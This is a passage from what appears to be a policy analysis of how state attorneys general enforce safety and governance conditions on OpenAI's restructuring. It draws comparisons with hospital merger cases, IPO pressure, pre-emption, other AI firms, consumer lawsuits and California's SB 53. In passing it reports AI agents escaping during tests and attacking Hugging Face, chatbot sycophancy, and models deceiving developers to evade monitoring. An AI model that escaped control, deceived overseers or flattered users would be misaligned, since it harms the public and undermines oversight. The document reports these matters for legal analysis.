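Earp also described the attorney general's right to enforce the agreement as contractual, not governmental. The agreement gives Dogwood the first right to enforce these promises and lets the attorney general act on its behalf if Dogwood does not take appropriate action within 40 days of a notice from him. In October 2026 HCA asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the state could not enforce a deal between two private parties (Fowler, 2026, *Hospital Operator Challenges NC AG's Power Over Merger*). A state senator called this argument "grasping at straws" (North Carolina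 Health News, 2026, *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority to enforce purchase*). The state was still defending its authority in late November (Price, 2026, *NC AG Defends Suit Over Alleged Hospital Quality Shortfalls*).

That argument would not work against Bonta, who signed the California memorandum himself. Dogwood's role is more worrying for OpenAI's critics. Dogwood is a separate charity whose money came from the sale, but the attorney general still ended up bringing the case. The OpenAI Foundation, which shares directors with the company, seems much less likely to sue it.

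A newer monitor, Affiliated Monitors, found two instances of potential noncompliance in 2025, according to WHQR's *Judge allows NC attorney general’s lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital* (2026). One involved the end of industrial rehabilitation services and reduced access to some others, and the other involved an immediate jeopardy finding. The ten-year period ends in early 2029. After that, HCA must keep providing the listed services unless the hospital lacks the qualified staff, an exception that is considerably easier to meet for a company that controls the hiring budget.

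### Rhode Island's $80 million

In 2021, Prospect Medical Holdings sought approval for a change in the ownership of two Rhode Island hospitals, Roger Williams Medical Center and Our Lady of Fatima. The state's attorney general, Peter Neronha, made approval conditional on $80 million going into an escrow account that his office controlled, according to its announcement, *Attorney General imposes unprecedented conditions on hospital ownership change*. Prospect also had to pay the hospitals' suppliers on time.

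Prospect's own figures, given to the state, show that it owed more than $24 million in bills over 90 days old by 31 October 2023. Neronha sued in November under a section of the state's hospital law that lets the attorney general seek immediate relief in court. In June 2024 Justice Brian Stern ordered Prospect to pay suppliers more than $17 million within 10 days, according to Providence Business News' *Fatima Hospital, Roger Williams Medical Center owner must pay vendors $17M*. The Public's Radio's *Judge orders owner of two Rhode Island hospitals to pay $17 million* reported that he wrote that Prospect had used the hospitals "as a private bank".

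Neronha and Stein sued within about five weeks of each other. Neronha had a court order in seven months, while North Carolina had no trial date after more than two and a half years. The comparison is imperfect because Rhode Island had a helpful statute and sought only a temporary order. But Neronha's claim was also easier to check, because a judge can see from a spreadsheet how long a bill has gone unpaid, whereas no comparable document shows whether HCA has "discontinued" an emergency service that still treats patients.

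Prospect filed for bankruptcy in January 2025 despite the court order, owing up to $10 billion to more than 100,000 creditors. Later that year, its bankruptcy estate wanted to close both hospitals. An interim agreement kept them open, partly with money from the escrow account, according to Providence Business News' *Transfer of Roger Williams, Fatima hospitals to state ownership*. The Centurion Foundation, a nonprofit, bought them in March 2026 with $101 million in bonds and an $18 million state backstop. Governor Daniel McKee said the state could not have kept them open during the bankruptcy without the escrow, according to Providence Business News' *Centurion Foundation buys Roger Williams, Fatima hospitals*.

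An escrow account gives a failing business more time but doesn't repair it. *To the Rescue?* (Providence Business News) reports that Centurion must now pay $12 million to $18 million a year on its debt and that Neronha has complained that the turnaround is too slow. *After deal to keep hospitals open, Rhode Island union disputes closure* (Donnis, 2026) reports that by September a union was disputing the closure of a home health agency. Still, keeping two hospitals open long enough to find a buyer was a real achievement, and promises alone probably wouldn't have done it.

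### Verity's bankruptcy

California's Verity hospitals show what can happen to conditions when an operator fails and the state holds no money. In December 2015 Attorney General Kamala Harris approved a deal in which the investment firm BlueMountain Capital took over six struggling nonprofit hospitals, later called Verity Health System. The buyer agreed to maintain charity care, lend the hospitals $150 million and spend $180 million on improvements, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2015). Two of the hospitals, O'Connor and St. Louise, had to offer acute and emergency care for ten years.

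Verity filed for bankruptcy on 31 August 2018. Federal bankruptcy law can let a judge sell a failed company's property free of other people's claims on it, because buyers pay more that way and creditors get more back. In *In re Verity Health Sys. of Cal., Inc.* (2018), Judge Ernest Robles of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California allowed Verity to sell the O'Connor and St. Louise hospitals to Santa Clara County "free and clear" of the 2015 conditions, three years into their ten-year term.

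Becerra, who had succeeded Harris, tried to stop the $235 million sale because the county had not accepted the conditions. Judge Robles ruled that Becerra had identified no statute that let him review a sale to a county, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge rejects attorney general's attempt to block sale of 2 California hospitals*. The sale closed early in 2019. Patients may have lost little, since a county government has its own reasons to run public hospitals, but a private buyer free of the same conditions would have been a greater concern.

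In September 2019 Becerra approved the sale of Verity's remaining hospitals to a private buyer, Strategic Global Management, on the condition that they stay open for at least five years and provide set amounts of charity care, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Clears Way for Sale of Verity Hospitals, With Strings* (2019). One of them, St. Francis Medical Center, later went up for sale again, to Prime Healthcare for more than $350 million. Becerra set 21 conditions on that sale, and Verity challenged three as too burdensome. Judge Robles overruled Becerra's objections and cleared the way for a sale without the disputed obligations, according to a report carried by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Verity had also asked the judge to find that Becerra had abused his discretion, but the two sides resolved that motion through the California Attorney General's *Stipulation Resolving Debtors’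 Emergency Motion for the Entry of an Order*.

The Verity case therefore shows that once a company is insolvent, a federal judge with duties to its creditors may decide how much of its deal with the state survives. It doesn't establish that bankruptcy always eliminates an attorney general's conditions. Verity challenged only three of the 21 conditions, so an owner or buyer may be willing to accept most of them if they cost little enough.

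### What held, and how OpenAI's terms compare

The most reliable protection in these cases was money the company did not control, such as the Blue Cross assets and the Rhode Island escrow, which both worked without the company's continued cooperation. Promises about conduct worked best when a court could measure compliance, and worst when they depended on an undefined word or on a company that had run out of cash.

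Independent monitors have a more mixed record. One gave Mission Hospital clean reports, which HCA then used in its defence, and another later found possible breaches there. A monitor is useful but can't make up for a vague standard. An expiry date makes a promise easier for a buyer to accept, but it also encourages a company that is losing a dispute to wait until the promise expires.

| Feature | Health care deals | OpenAI terms |
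|---|---|---|
| Money the company can't spend | Rhode Island controlled $80 million and used part of it to keep hospitals open | None; the Foundation pays for the state's experts only when it proposes certain major changes |
| Independent monitor | Mission Hospital had one, with mixed results | None; executives meet California officials, and the company writes its own annual report |
| Duration | Usually five to ten years | No end date in California; both sides must agree to end the memorandum |
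| Duties a judge can measure | Overdue bills, minimum charity care, an open emergency department | Separate directors, a 21-day notice period, a published report |
| Duties a judge would struggle to measure | The level of care at Mission Hospital | Whether a safety review was good enough, or whether measures to protect teenagers were adequate |
| Organisations that owe the duties | California has named parent companies and affiliates | The California memorandum covers only the Foundation, though many promises concern the company |
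| Route to a court order | Rhode Island has a statute for immediate relief; North Carolina sued on a contract | California would sue on a contract; both states can bring an ordinary charity suit |

OpenAI's terms last longer than those in the usual hospital deal. They also have an advantage that the table doesn't show, which is that the nonprofit still exists and can replace the company's directors. Mission Health sold its hospitals to HCA, changed its name and began to wind down, so it could not correct HCA's conduct from inside. In principle, the OpenAI Foundation can correct the company's conduct at any time without going to court.

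The absence of money and a monitor from the OpenAI conditions is harder to excuse. *Attorney General's Conditions to Change in Control and Governance* (2018), which California's Attorney General issued in approving the merger that created the hospital group CommonSpirit Health, made its terms legally binding on a list of related organisations, including the new parent. Bonta's office therefore knew how to write conditions that covered a whole corporate group, although in hospital cases it had the power to refuse consent. It could also have asked OpenAI to put money in escrow, for instance $500 million that the state could spend on outside safety testers if the company cut back its own testing. OpenAI would hardly have noticed the cost, but it might well have resisted giving the state so much practical control.

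### Emergency rooms and safety reviews

If Mission Hospital closed its emergency department, ambulance crews would know within the hour, but if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee approved a dangerous model after reading a two-page summary, probably nobody outside the company would find out. Later events would not reliably show whether the committee had done its job well, because a dangerous model might cause no harm for months, or ever, and even a careful review can miss a flaw that leads to disaster.

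Outsiders can also see a hospital's work. North Carolina built its case on affidavits from patients and staff and on federal inspection reports. Very few people, most of whom work for OpenAI, see how the company tests an unreleased model.

Hospitals also have standards set by outside bodies. HCA's list of services refers to a Level II trauma programme, and North Carolina defines that level using criteria from the American College of Surgeons. The state's expert, a doctor with 27 years of experience, could say that Mission's staffing plan provided too few staff for adequate emergency care. An expert witness could criticise a safety review at OpenAI, but would have only the company's own framework to judge it against.

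The attorneys general could narrow this difference by asking for measurable duties, such as giving outside testers a set number of days with a model before its release. A breach would then be much easier to prove, but a company could meet such a duty without achieving its purpose. HCA's defence is that the services on its list still exist, whatever their quality. Similarly, OpenAI could give outside testers all the promised days and then ignore what they found.

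## What could weaken or end the conditions

The conditions on OpenAI have no end date, unlike HCA's promises about Mission Hospital, which expire in 2029. They can fail only if somebody gives them up, changes them or stops enforcing them, and the Foundation's directors are best placed to do so.

### The Foundation's own decisions

If the Foundation's board surrendered the Class N stock, it would lose its power to choose the company's directors, and ordinary stockholders would presumably elect them instead. Most of the other conditions would formally remain in force, including the clauses on the safety committee, the mission-only rule and the meetings with Bonta's office. In the California Department of Justice's memorandum, only the paragraphs on control and consent rights depend on the Foundation holding that stock.

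The conditions would be hard to keep in practice if the Foundation held a large minority stake in the company but no longer controlled it. If the company's new directors stopped cooperating with the safety committee, Bonta could sue only the Foundation, for breaking a promise it no longer had the means to keep. The committee's contract with the company might still help. But under paragraph 13, the company needs the Foundation's consent to end its agreement to supply the Foundation with staff and technology, and paragraph 9 doesn't protect the committee's approval right in the same way.

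The Foundation could also keep the stock and agree to weaker terms. The parties foresaw this, since paragraph 19 covers an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors. Bonta would have 21 days to object or go to court.

The mission-only rule is less well protected. It isn't on paragraph 19's list, which covers the company's mission and the rights of the Class N stock. The Foundation's consent rights don't clearly cover it either, unless the rule is in the article of the certificate that states the mission. The company's board could therefore propose deleting the rule, and other stockholders could outvote the Foundation. Bonta would argue that paragraph 8 commits OpenAI to a lasting rule, and Delaware's right to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" would almost certainly apply. The Foundation could also dismiss the directors who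 made the proposal.

OpenAI's critics mostly worry that the Foundation will keep its stock but defer to the company, rather than openly surrender its control. Orson Aguilar, the director of LatinoProsperity, said the nonprofit "continues to operate under the influence of the for-profit it supposedly oversees", as quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, a reprint of CalMatters' reporting. If he is right, the company has little reason to seek a surrender, because it gives up nothing by having a sympathetic Foundation board, while a surrender of the stock would give the two attorneys general a simple case to bring. A surrender becomes more likely if investors make it a condition of investing.

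### A stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026. The company said a listing "may be a while" because some things were easier to do as a private company (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year. By 1 December OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Exame (*OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões*, 2026).

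Traders on the prediction market Kalshi expect a longer wait. In late November, prices there implied about a 28% chance that OpenAI would officially announce an offering by June 2027 and a 50% chance by October, according to Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026).

Reports of the filing and the delay mention no plan to change the Class N stock or any of the conditions, but the filing is confidential and could contain one. Under US securities rules, OpenAI has to publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Bonta might learn of a planned change sooner, because the Foundation would owe him 21 days' notice before consenting to any change listed in paragraph 19. But a listing that left the Class N stock unchanged wouldn't be a change of control, so it wouldn't trigger that notice. The Foundation would have to approve the listing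 only if the new shares came with a vote on directors.

The greater danger is what investors could demand while OpenAI needs their money. They pressed for a more conventional structure in 2024 and largely got one. In September 2026 OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but interest fell short (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). That autumn it was instead trying to raise up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

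OpenAI's operating loss in its most recent quarter was about $13.5 billion, some of it non-cash expenses such as pay in shares. At that rate, $20 billion equals about four and a half months of losses. A company in this position would find it hard to refuse a large investor who disliked the Foundation's powers. If fundraising failed altogether, OpenAI could go bankrupt, and bankruptcy could override the conditions, as it did at the Verity hospitals.

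Still, the investors in Exame's account are complaining about money. They doubt that OpenAI deserves a valuation close to that of its rival Anthropic, which lost $567 million in the same period. Nobody in that account blames the Foundation, so the main reason to expect a governance demand is what happened in 2024.

Once OpenAI's shares trade publicly, directors would face daily pressure from the share price. If the safety committee halted a major model, the price might drop that morning, and employees paid in shares would notice. The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore the drop. But investors won't always favour speed. Anthropic's shares fell almost 30% from their first-day peak within about a week of its November listing, during a wider sell-off in technology stocks that Teleborsa links partly to questions about AI safety. It is hard to say how much those questions contributed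 to the fall.

A listing would also make it easier to sue over the directors' balancing duty. Plaintiffs would need to hold only $2 million of stock, rather than 2% of the shares, which would be worth $25 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Many more investors could accuse OpenAI's directors of giving too much to the public, though on safety and security issues the directors could answer that the certificate forbade them to consider returns.

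The same change could help people who want more caution. A wealthy supporter of AI safety could buy $2 million of shares and sue over too little caution. Someone with a single share might try to enforce the mission-only rule, arguing that the ownership threshold applies only to claims about balancing, which this rule forbids. OpenAI would reply that the rule is just a special version of the balancing duty. Either plaintiff would face the courts' usual deference to directors, and probably a demand to let the board decide first whether the company should sue.

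Listed companies must also publish details of substantial dealings with their own directors. If OpenAI were listed, the attorneys general would routinely learn about contracts like the one with Cerebras, which came to light through the Musk litigation.

The main American stock exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors but exempt a company when one holder has more than half the voting power in director elections. The Foundation's Class N stock would probably qualify OpenAI for this exemption if it went public. In that case, the memorandum's own requirement of an independent majority would matter more after the listing than before it.

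### New attorneys general

Both attorneys general easily won re-election on 3 November 2026. Bonta had about 63.7% of the vote to Republican Michael Gates's 36.2%, according to International Business Times UK's *Filipino American Rob Bonta Wins California AG Race After 100th Lawsuit* (2026). Jennings had about 64.5% against David Graham with 82% of ballots counted, according to WHYY's *Kathy Jennings wins third term as Delaware attorney general*.

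The officials' new terms run until January 2031, so they can enforce the conditions they negotiated for four more years if they stay in office. Kamala Harris and Xavier Becerra, Bonta's predecessors as California attorney general, both left mid-term for jobs in Washington. California's two-term limit bars Bonta from running again in 2030.

Both winners have taken a hard line on OpenAI. After the election, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety," as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Jennings has spoken less about the company recently. When she announced her decision in 2025, she said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Not for Private Gain quoted that remark to both her supporters and OpenAI. News of her subpoena broke the day before the election.

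OpenAI was not a prominent issue in either race. Bonta campaigned on his lawsuits against the Trump administration, announcing the hundredth in October. Jennings campaigned on falling violent crime and her own legal challenges to Trump. Their successors could therefore neglect the conditions without breaking a promise to voters.

The conditions could weaken through neglect, without any formal step. The meetings with OpenAI could lapse, and an uninterested official could let the 21 days after a notice pass without acting. If a later attorney general tried to revive the conditions, OpenAI might argue that the state had accepted its conduct, much as HCA has argued in North Carolina.

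Other states could maintain some pressure. A coalition of 42 attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI within days of its June IPO filing, and New York demanded records on advertising, user data, minors and internal policies (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). These attorneys general can use their own states' consumer laws, but only California's can sue under the California memorandum.

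### What the states stand to lose

California has a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The memorandum's recitals credit the company with "thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars of positive economic impact" a year and cite the prospect of more tax revenue. In paragraph 1, OpenAI agrees to keep the headquarters of both the Foundation and the company in the state.

That pledge has a wide exception. It is subject to the Foundation board's "ability to advance the mission" and to both boards' fiduciary duties under Delaware law. Directors who concluded that the mission required a move to Texas could move the company after giving 21 days' notice, and they would be the first to decide whether the exception applied. But if they wanted to leave because a California court had ordered expensive safety controls, the move would arguably be a decision about safety, and the mission-only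 rule would bar them from considering the savings.

Moving OpenAI's headquarters out of California wouldn't cancel the memorandum, because no clause ends if the headquarters leaves. California's charity law would still apply if the Foundation did business in the state. But the state would lose jobs and taxes, and the fear of losing them could make an attorney general slower to sue.

That fear was present in 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asianet Newsable, OpenAI spent months presenting itself as central to California's economy, and San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Bonta to stress that the company was staying in the city. Bonta was ready to sue but held back after OpenAI accepted several terms. In a call, Altman reportedly told Bonta that OpenAI would neither leave California nor sue the state if Bonta blocked the restructuring. If the account is accurate,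 Altman gave up his most obvious threat, though he also reminded Bonta of what California could lose.

Delaware has its own stake in keeping OpenAI, because the state earns much of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. In a statement on the day of the agreement, Senator Chris Coons said he hoped OpenAI would call Delaware home "for many years" (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). The headquarters pledge doesn't help Jennings, because it covers offices and not the state of incorporation. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. If the Foundation also moved its incorporation out of Delaware, Jennings would lose the clearest basis for her authority over it. Her right to advance notice should at least cover such a move. OpenAI has announced no plan for one.

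The phrase "sweetheart deal" comes from San Jose Inside's headline, and the critics quoted in the article were less blunt. Aguilar said the agreement reflected the "tremendous influence of a corporation", and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation feared that other startups would copy the arrangement to avoid taxes.

California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI is evidence against the strongest version of the charge, that Bonta was too dependent on the company to confront it. He sued even though the state had more to lose by then than in 2025. AI investment in California made up between three-quarters and 90% of all US venture capital that year, depending on which of the Los Angeles Times's two comparisons is used. Besides penalties, Bonta wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

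The lawsuit is weaker evidence about the 2025 terms, because an official can be lenient one year and strict the next, particularly after an attack that made headlines worldwide. Bonta also filed it 13 days after the election, under laws unrelated to the memorandum. The critics could fairly say that he needed consumer and nuisance law because he had settled for too little under charity law.

### Federal pre-emption

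Congress can override state law (pre-emption), and some in Washington want it to do so for AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July. Supporters tried again in the autumn through the annual defence bill. Bonta joined 36 attorneys general from both parties in opposing the attempt (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). In their letter, they defended the states' use of existing laws as well as new ones.

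Congress left the provision out. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The dispute was continuing in October 2026, when Bonta's office listed his opposition to federal limits among its work on AI.

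Measures like these are poorly suited to overriding the conditions on OpenAI. Charity law applies to museums as well as AI developers, and the Foundation's directors have a duty to serve its mission whatever the company makes. The House's 2025 ban would have allowed such general laws if states applied them to AI in the same way as to comparable systems. The mission-only rule is a clause in a private company's certificate, not a state regulation, and ordinary corporate law lets companies adopt such clauses.

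The memorandum is more exposed because it is an agreement with a state and parts of it concern the release of AI models. OpenAI could argue that California used charity law to regulate AI by contract. The Supreme Court's decision in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) would help the state answer that argument. Frequent flyers had sued the airline for changing its loyalty programme. A federal statute barred states from enforcing their own laws on airline prices, routes and services, so the court rejected the claims under Illinois's consumer fraud law. It let the contract claims go ahead because the airline had taken on those obligations itself.

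Like the airline in *Wolens*, OpenAI made its promises voluntarily, but it made them to a state that was threatening to sue, not to private customers. A judge might find that difference important. Even so, *Wolens* suggests that a broad federal statute would endanger California's 2026 lawsuit, which relies on consumer law, more than it would endanger the 2025 memorandum.

OpenAI didn't mention federal law in its public reply to that lawsuit, as the Associated Press reported it, but its lawyers could still raise pre-emption in court. The more likely federal threat to the conditions is indirect. If Congress gave a federal agency the main responsibility for AI safety, a future attorney general would have a defensible reason to stop paying attention.

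### Terms that don't depend on who holds office

Bonta's office signed the memorandum on behalf of the people of California, so it passes to his successors. It doesn't expire, and under paragraph 27 OpenAI can't cancel it without the state's written consent.

The memorandum protects the state from OpenAI, but a future attorney general could release the company with a signature. Nothing in the memorandum requires a public hearing, a reason or a judge's approval. If California Attorney General Rob Bonta had obtained a court order in 2025, his successors would have needed a judge to lift it. He may still get an order through the lawsuit, but a successor could settle or drop the case before judgment.

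The company's certificate of incorporation is harder to change quietly. Under Delaware law, the board must propose any amendment and the stockholders must approve it, so neither an investor nor an attorney general can remove the mission-only rule alone. Investors who buy shares in a public listing will buy them with that rule already in force. If a future attorney general released OpenAI from the memorandum, the certificate would not change, and the Foundation's directors would still owe their duties to the mission under Delaware law.

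## Whether the same powers reach other AI companies

Jennings and Bonta could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled the business and wanted to exchange its stake for something else. No charity controls OpenAI's main American competitors, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If one of them reorganised, the change would not involve charitable assets, and an attorney general would have no charitable beneficiaries to represent.

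The attorneys general had leverage because of the transaction as well as OpenAI's charitable status. Delaware and California had much the same powers over OpenAI during its first eight years, but as far as the public record shows, they secured no safety commitments until OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the formal structure that looks most like OpenAI's. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before a public share sale, describes the company as a Delaware PBC whose purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special Class T shares, which generally let it elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard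 Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how this power was to grow from one of five directors to two and then three.

The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it pursues an aim and has no named beneficiaries. An attorney general who wanted authority over it would have to argue that it is really a charity. A charitable trust ordinarily has to serve charitable purposes exclusively. Although benefiting humanity sounds charitable, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees who balance the public's interests "alongside the interests of Anthropic's stockholders". The Class T shares also carry no right to dividends or sale proceeds, so they give the Trust no wealth for an attorney general to protect, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion when OpenAI's restructuring closed.

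The argument isn't hopeless, because the power to choose a board could itself be valuable property. But it would be novel, and a judge would notice that nobody donated money to Anthropic as a charity.

Anthropic's founders also have a counterweight to the Trust, because a company of theirs holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Before the filing, Fortune (2026) had described a different override, held by a supermajority of investors. At OpenAI, only the Foundation's directors can give up the Class N stock, and Bonta can go to court if they do it for bad reasons. If Anthropic's founders and employees overruled the Trust, they wouldn't have to give any attorney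 general 21 days' notice.

The OpenAI Foundation has more outside supervision than Anthropic's trustees but is less independent of the company it oversees. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, while Anthropic intends its trustees to have no financial interest in the company.

Corporate law gives states a little more power over Anthropic. Its directors have the usual balancing duty of a PBC, and since its shares began trading in November 2026, a stockholder with at least $2 million in shares can sue to enforce that duty. A state pension fund could easily own that much. Jennings could also seek to revoke the company's charter, but that would be as impractical as it was against OpenAI.

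Anthropic's listing was far larger than most transactions that charity regulators review. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported that the company hoped to sell roughly $100 billion of shares, at a valuation that people familiar with the plan put between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. The company needed the SEC to declare its registration effective, but charity law gave no attorney general a right to notice or a veto. Federal law also prevents states from requiring their own registration of shares listed on a national exchange, although they can still sue over fraud in the sale.

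### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to a PBC. It dropped that status the next year, which its owners could do without asking an attorney general. Elon Musk was meanwhile suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose. Lyn (2026) reported that Grok now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which listed its shares on 12 June 2026. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, so neither Bonta nor Jennings has any charity or incorporation power over it.

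Google DeepMind is an English AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that DeepMind isn't a Delaware company. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had asked for an independent legal structure of a kind nonprofits use, and that Google had ended the talks. Such a structure would have brought DeepMind closer to OpenAI's position, and English charity regulators might have had a say over it, depending on the form it took. As things stand, the relevant directors are Alphabet's, and they owe their duties to that Delaware business corporation and its stockholders.

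Meta was also founded as an ordinary Delaware corporation, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes. Its directors can delay a dangerous model. If a stockholder challenged the delay, they would defend it as good for the company in the long run, and a court would almost certainly accept the decision. Meta has no equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only rule, and no attorney general can require one.

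None of these companies has announced a transaction that would need an attorney general's consent under charity law. An attorney general could challenge a merger under antitrust law, but would have to argue about competition instead of safety.

Charity law covers nonprofit developers such as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, whose models are much less powerful than OpenAI's. Founders who want to avoid the supervision OpenAI received therefore have an incentive to start an ordinary company instead of a nonprofit.

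### Consumer law in 2026

Every state has a consumer protection law against deceptive business practices, and most also prohibit unfair ones. These laws apply to a company because it sells to the state's residents, whatever its legal form.

Attorneys general began with letters, and in December 2025 a group of 42 wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and several smaller firms about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the attorneys general cited at least six deaths.

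Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, and it named Altman personally. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's office alleged that the company and Altman had marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while suppressing internal safety warnings. It sought damages and an end to the practices. Florida prosecutors were already running a criminal investigation into the chatbot's conversations with a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University.

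On 12 June the New York attorney general's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 attorneys general. Lyn reported that they sought records on advertising and data, as well as information about OpenAI's deep learning models and "sycophancy", a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (theinnovationattorney, 2026) explains that states have worked this way for decades, with one office leading the inquiry, serving a single subpoena and sharing the evidence. This lets small states take part in inquiries they could not staff alone.

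After the attack on Hugging Face, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a letter from 15 states. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), published on 3 August, the states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, protect whistleblowers, and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it was able to run them responsibly. That last demand went further than anything in the 2025 conditions, but OpenAI could ignore it without breaking the law. The request to preserve documents was harder to ignore, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

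Eight states then sued OpenAI on 14 October. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) names them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) lists only seven by name as having filed that day, but it quotes the attorney general of the eighth, Iowa. Florida had sued four months earlier. California sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, and Oregon sued on 17 November, bringing the total to at least 11 states.

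The states coordinated the October cases, but each sued in its own courts. They mainly alleged that OpenAI had misled people about ChatGPT's safety and endangered public health. They also raised the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's other escaped agents, so consumer protection lawyers in states with no connection to OpenAI's charity were now litigating over model testing. Idaho wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". According to Mint, Arizona argued that OpenAI had drifted from its original public-interest mission. Arizona can't supervise a Delaware charity based in California as Jennings and Bonta can, but it can try to use the departure from that mission as evidence against the company.

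West Virginia sued eight OpenAI entities, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. California's 2025 memorandum looks narrower because the state can enforce it only against the Foundation.

Consumer law can also produce results against a company that charity law doesn't reach. In August 2026 Meta resolved claims by nearly every state by agreeing to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. But the states had begun the litigation in 2023, and Meta settled only during a trial.

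### How the two tools differ

| | Charity law | Consumer protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before a charity gives up property or control, or after its directors breach a duty | Usually after a company has misled or harmed people |
| Reach | Among the main developers, only OpenAI | Any developer that does business with the state's residents |
| Who sets the standard | The charity's founders, through its stated purpose, and its directors, through their judgement | The company, through its public claims, and a judge, who decides what is unfair |
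| Remedy | Orders protecting the charity, removal of directors, or terms negotiated before a transaction | Penalties, repayment, damages, injunctions, or terms negotiated in a settlement |

Charity law's great advantage in 2025 was timing, because OpenAI accepted a safety committee with power over releases before anyone had shown that its models had hurt someone outside the company through a cyberattack. Consumer cases normally start with a misleading claim or an injury, though a false assurance can be illegal before it causes harm. Oregon is suing OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion, even though the state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no specific incident there had prompted the suit, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

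The agreements OpenAI made in advance didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face either. Acting early is worth less when the terms let the company decide how carefully it tests. A consumer settlement reached three years late could contain much stricter terms.

Consumer law also has a problem with standards, because a company that promises less gives a state less to sue over. A rival that had published nothing about its testing would have been harder to sue than OpenAI, even if its testing was worse. A state could still claim that the testing was unfair or a public nuisance, but a judge would then have to decide how much care was required.

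### SB 53 and California's attorney general

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) addresses part of this problem by requiring public disclosures from developers. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX very probably all qualify.

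Each company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses internally. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. It must report certain serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

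Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under the act. The court sets each penalty, up to $1 million, according to how serious the violation was. Bonta therefore has a power over Anthropic and Meta that somewhat resembles what he negotiated with OpenAI. He can hold them to a written safety procedure, even when no charity or deceived customer is involved.

The act largely lets each company decide what goes in its framework, so a developer can write an undemanding one and comply with it. Critics already accuse OpenAI of doing something like this with the framework it published in May. The reporting duty is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe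 as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

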